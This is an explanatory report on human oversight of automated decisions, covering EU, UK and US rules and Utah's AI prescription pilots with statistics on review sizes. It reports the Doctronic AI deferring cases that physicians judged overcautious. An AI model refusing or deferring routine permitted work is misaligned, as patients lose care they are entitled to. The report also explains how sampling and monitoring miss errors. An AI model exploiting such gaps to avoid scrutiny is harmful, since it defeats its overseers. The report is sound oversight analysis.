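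Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs how companies design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or decide who gets public benefits. It does not cover a person's rights after a decision. Whoever oversees such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

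Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement to make overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since the students Skitka trained to recognise this bias still followed many wrong instructions.

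The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Britain inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human review it on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt an organisation from the rules.

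For most decisions, then, British law relies on people to object, and in Michigan few of the people wrongly accused of fraud did.

### American rules for doctors' software and insurers' refusals

Under a 2016 law, the FDA doesn't regulate decision-support software as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and make its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

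In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance isn't binding, and the 2016 law hasn't changed.

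To qualify for the exemption, software must let doctors check its reasoning, but doctors don't have to do so. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians' scores fell when GPT-4o gave them flawed advice, even though they were free to question it.

State laws on health insurance require more of the human reviewer. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal to pay a claim or authorise treatment in advance when the refusal is based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. California has had a similar law since January 2025. Insurers can still let software approve treatment without human review.

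Arizona's law doesn't set a minimum time for each review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor who worked that fast would break Arizona's requirement of independent judgement, but a regulator would need the insurer's time records to prove it. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers who pay for their workers' health care directly, because federal law governs those plans.

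### Authority that an agent has to earn

On 13 October 2026, the AMA released a framework for agents that do clinical work. As Kallur explains in the *National Law Review*, its main principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Authority and oversight can then change as the evidence, risk or technology changes.

Under the framework, health care providers ask what clinical function the AI performs, what evidence shows that it can perform it, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under what conditions, and who is responsible. Responsibility should depend on how much control each participant had, what they knew about the risks, and whether they could have prevented the harm. On that basis, a doctor with 90 seconds per case would bear less of the blame than whoever set the caseload.

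This is more open to autonomy than the AMA's June policy, which called AI an assistive tool. But the framework isn't binding, and the principle doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI practising medicine alone should have to meet very high standards, and he doesn't think it can (reported in HealthDay, 2026).

### Utah's prescription renewals

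Utah is trying out a version of earned authority. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with a licensing authority not to enforce particular rules against one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. Doctronic signed such an agreement in October 2025. The agreement lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, at $4 per renewal according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

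A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug still works. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it passes complicated cases to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

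The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) would reduce doctors' review of the AI's prescription renewals in stages. Doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescription reached a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients after it did. They would then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required levels.

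#### What the first reviews found

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It deferred the other 28% to a physician, who judged 31% of the deferrals overcautious.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
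|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) | 720 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 193 | 87 (found this overcautious) | 280 |

The 65 matter most because those renewals would have gone out if no one had reviewed them, though they weren't necessarily dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

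Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* shows that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. Doctronic's physicians judged each case mainly on what the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem its questions had not covered.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that in 97% of cases at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could raise the 91% figure but never lower it. A fair comparison would also have sent some of the approved renewals to a second physician, to see how many they would have questioned.

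In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for Utah's medical licensing board, state officials report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable sign of competence, but an agreement rate partly reflects how much doctors differ, and two doctors can agree and both be wrong. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the board that such rates don't by themselves show a tool is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence before any move to autonomous renewals.

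#### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works before a prescription is renewed, so renewal isn't a clerical task. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

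The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it does little to address the board's larger worry about what happens once doctors stop reviewing every case.

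The board did get some changes. The state removed two drugs, butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, and now has a working group with the board. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before the office can approve its move to after-the-fact review. Under the original terms, 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure pills could have been enough to move blood thinners to that kind of review as well.

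Another dispute is about medical records. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not, for instance, a recent test showing that their kidneys are failing. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It still recommended only encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. It argued that doctors and pharmacists also often renew prescriptions with little information, and that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. For blood thinners, it proposed extra questions about bleeding, a first renewal of 30 days and a doctor's visit at about day 90.

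Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that a doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal in October 2026. The agreement's first term ended that month, and the state doesn't extend such agreements automatically.

#### Who answers for a bad renewal

The agreement leaves patients free to sue. But Doctronic claimed in its public terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. The office's current rules forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and require them either to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to self-insure.

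Every renewal also carries a licensed physician's name, which the office describes as putting an accountable practitioner behind each order. Yet in its agreement with Doctronic, the state promised not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, if they had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to physicians, who might otherwise be blamed for errors they had little control over. But once they check only 5% to 10% of renewals, a physician's name on an order will be little assurance of accountability.

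Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, thinks the pilot should be analysed carefully, not dismissed outright, because cost and distance keep many patients from seeing a doctor. But TechTarget reports that she finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. She also warns that a company may change its system substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny.

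### From renewals to new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering Utah patients acne prescriptions that no clinician writes. The patient scans their face with a phone, and the app scores the acne's severity and picks from eight creams and gels. It can't treat children, pregnant women or severe cases. The company met with the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

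Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that two physicians must review each early prescription. The app moves to lighter review only if its decisions match the physicians' at least 95% of the time and it never misses a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription when the patient shouldn't have the drug. A third company, Legion Health, must meet stricter thresholds for renewing psychiatric drugs, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

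| | Review before sending | Review after sending | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients at first, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, no missed hard stops |

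Doctronic's 91% would have failed either of the other companies' tests. The low figure may partly reflect harder cases, since Doctronic covers conditions ranging from asthma to depression.

If a severe adverse event or critical system failure occurs in the acne pilot, autonomous prescribing pauses and full human review resumes. The company must report the event or failure within 24 hours.

### What a review of 100 cases can show

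Suppose doctors review *n* cases and find no errors. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3 divided by *n*. The table also shows how often a review of each size would contain no errors if the true rate were 1%.

| Cases reviewed, no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as | Chance of seeing no errors if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
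| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The app could therefore handle its first 100 acne patients perfectly even if its long-run rate of serious mistakes was 3%. After 500 reviews without a serious mistake, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable when the likely harm is red or peeling skin. A group of blood thinners that passed 250 reviews without an error could still have an error rate of 1.2%, and some of those patients might bleed to death. The number of cases that doctors review beforehand should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Utah's lower number for acne creams than for renewals fits this principle, but Doctronic's rule is the same 250 reviews for blood thinners as for vitamins.

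These figures assume that reviewers catch every error in the cases they review. If they catch only half, a clean review of 250 cases is consistent with an error rate of about 2.4%.

Requiring 95% agreement on 100 cases is also a loose test. An app that doctors would agree with only 92% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of reaching 95%. Nolla's second requirement is stricter, because a single missed hard stop means failure, but it tests a rule only when a patient should trigger it. If 3 of the first 100 patients are pregnant, the review tests the pregnancy rule only three times.

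The reviews also describe the system as it was at the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its deferrals overcautious. The tuned system would be less cautious than the one the doctors reviewed, so a state that wanted the earlier evidence to count would have to restart some of the reviews.

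#### Ten per cent of how many?

Once an agent has passed its early reviews, a monthly check of 10% of its decisions is much more likely to find errors in a busy service than in a small one. If an app issues 2,000 prescriptions a month with a 1% error rate, a sample of 200 would contain no errors in 13% of months. If it issues 100 a month with the same error rate, a sample of 10 would contain no errors in 90% of months. Checking a minimum number of cases would protect a small service's patients better than checking a fixed percentage.

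Sampling is poor at finding any particular mistake. If reviewers check 10% of cases, a patient who gets the wrong drug has a 90% chance that no one will review their case. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to staged withdrawal partly on these grounds, warning Utah that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The objection is strongest for harms that doctors can't undo. For other harms, the state may learn more about the system from a good random sample than from a tired doctor who approves every case.

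### What each check catches, and when

The laws and pilots use five main checks, which catch different mistakes at different times.

| Check | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | A single bad decision | Rare errors, and facts nobody collected | Before the decision takes effect |
| Monitoring by someone who can step in | Sudden or visible trouble | Mistakes that look normal | Minutes to days |
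| Random sampling | A frequent error | A rare error, and most individual cases | Weeks |
| Appeal | A harm the person notices and contests | Errors nobody contests | Weeks to years |
| Outside audit | A faulty method, or weak internal checks | Whatever goes wrong between audits | Months to years |

A patient whose blood thinner is due for renewal may have developed an ulcer without realising it. The AI asks about bleeding, the patient reports none, and the AI recommends renewal. A doctor who must approve the recommendation sees the same answers and will probably agree, unless they ask about something the AI didn't, such as tiredness or stomach pain.

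The pharmacist is the nearest thing to a monitor. The prescription shows that it came from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. This works if the pharmacist knows the patient or spots a clash with another drug. Automatic checks for drift in the AI's inputs wouldn't help because nothing about this request is unusual.

An appeal won't help either, because the patient got what they asked for and has no reason to complain until the bleeding starts. Appeals are much better suited to an insurer's refusal, which the patient knows about and wants changed. A law that relies on people to object therefore protects them far better against wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals.

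The patient's regular doctor might notice the problem, but Doctronic doesn't notify the original prescriber of a renewal. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that informing the prescriber is up to the patient, though the renewal does appear in the shared pharmacy database. An automatic message to the prescriber would be an easy way to add a check by someone who doesn't work for the company.

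Outside auditors can look for this kind of mistake without waiting for a patient to get hurt. FOX 13 News reports that Utah's October expansion added a network of evaluators that includes a Stanford research centre, although the state still decides which companies take part. An auditor could simulate 300 patients on blood thinners, each with a warning sign a good doctor would ask about, and count how many got a renewal. If none did, the auditor could be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 1% of such patients.
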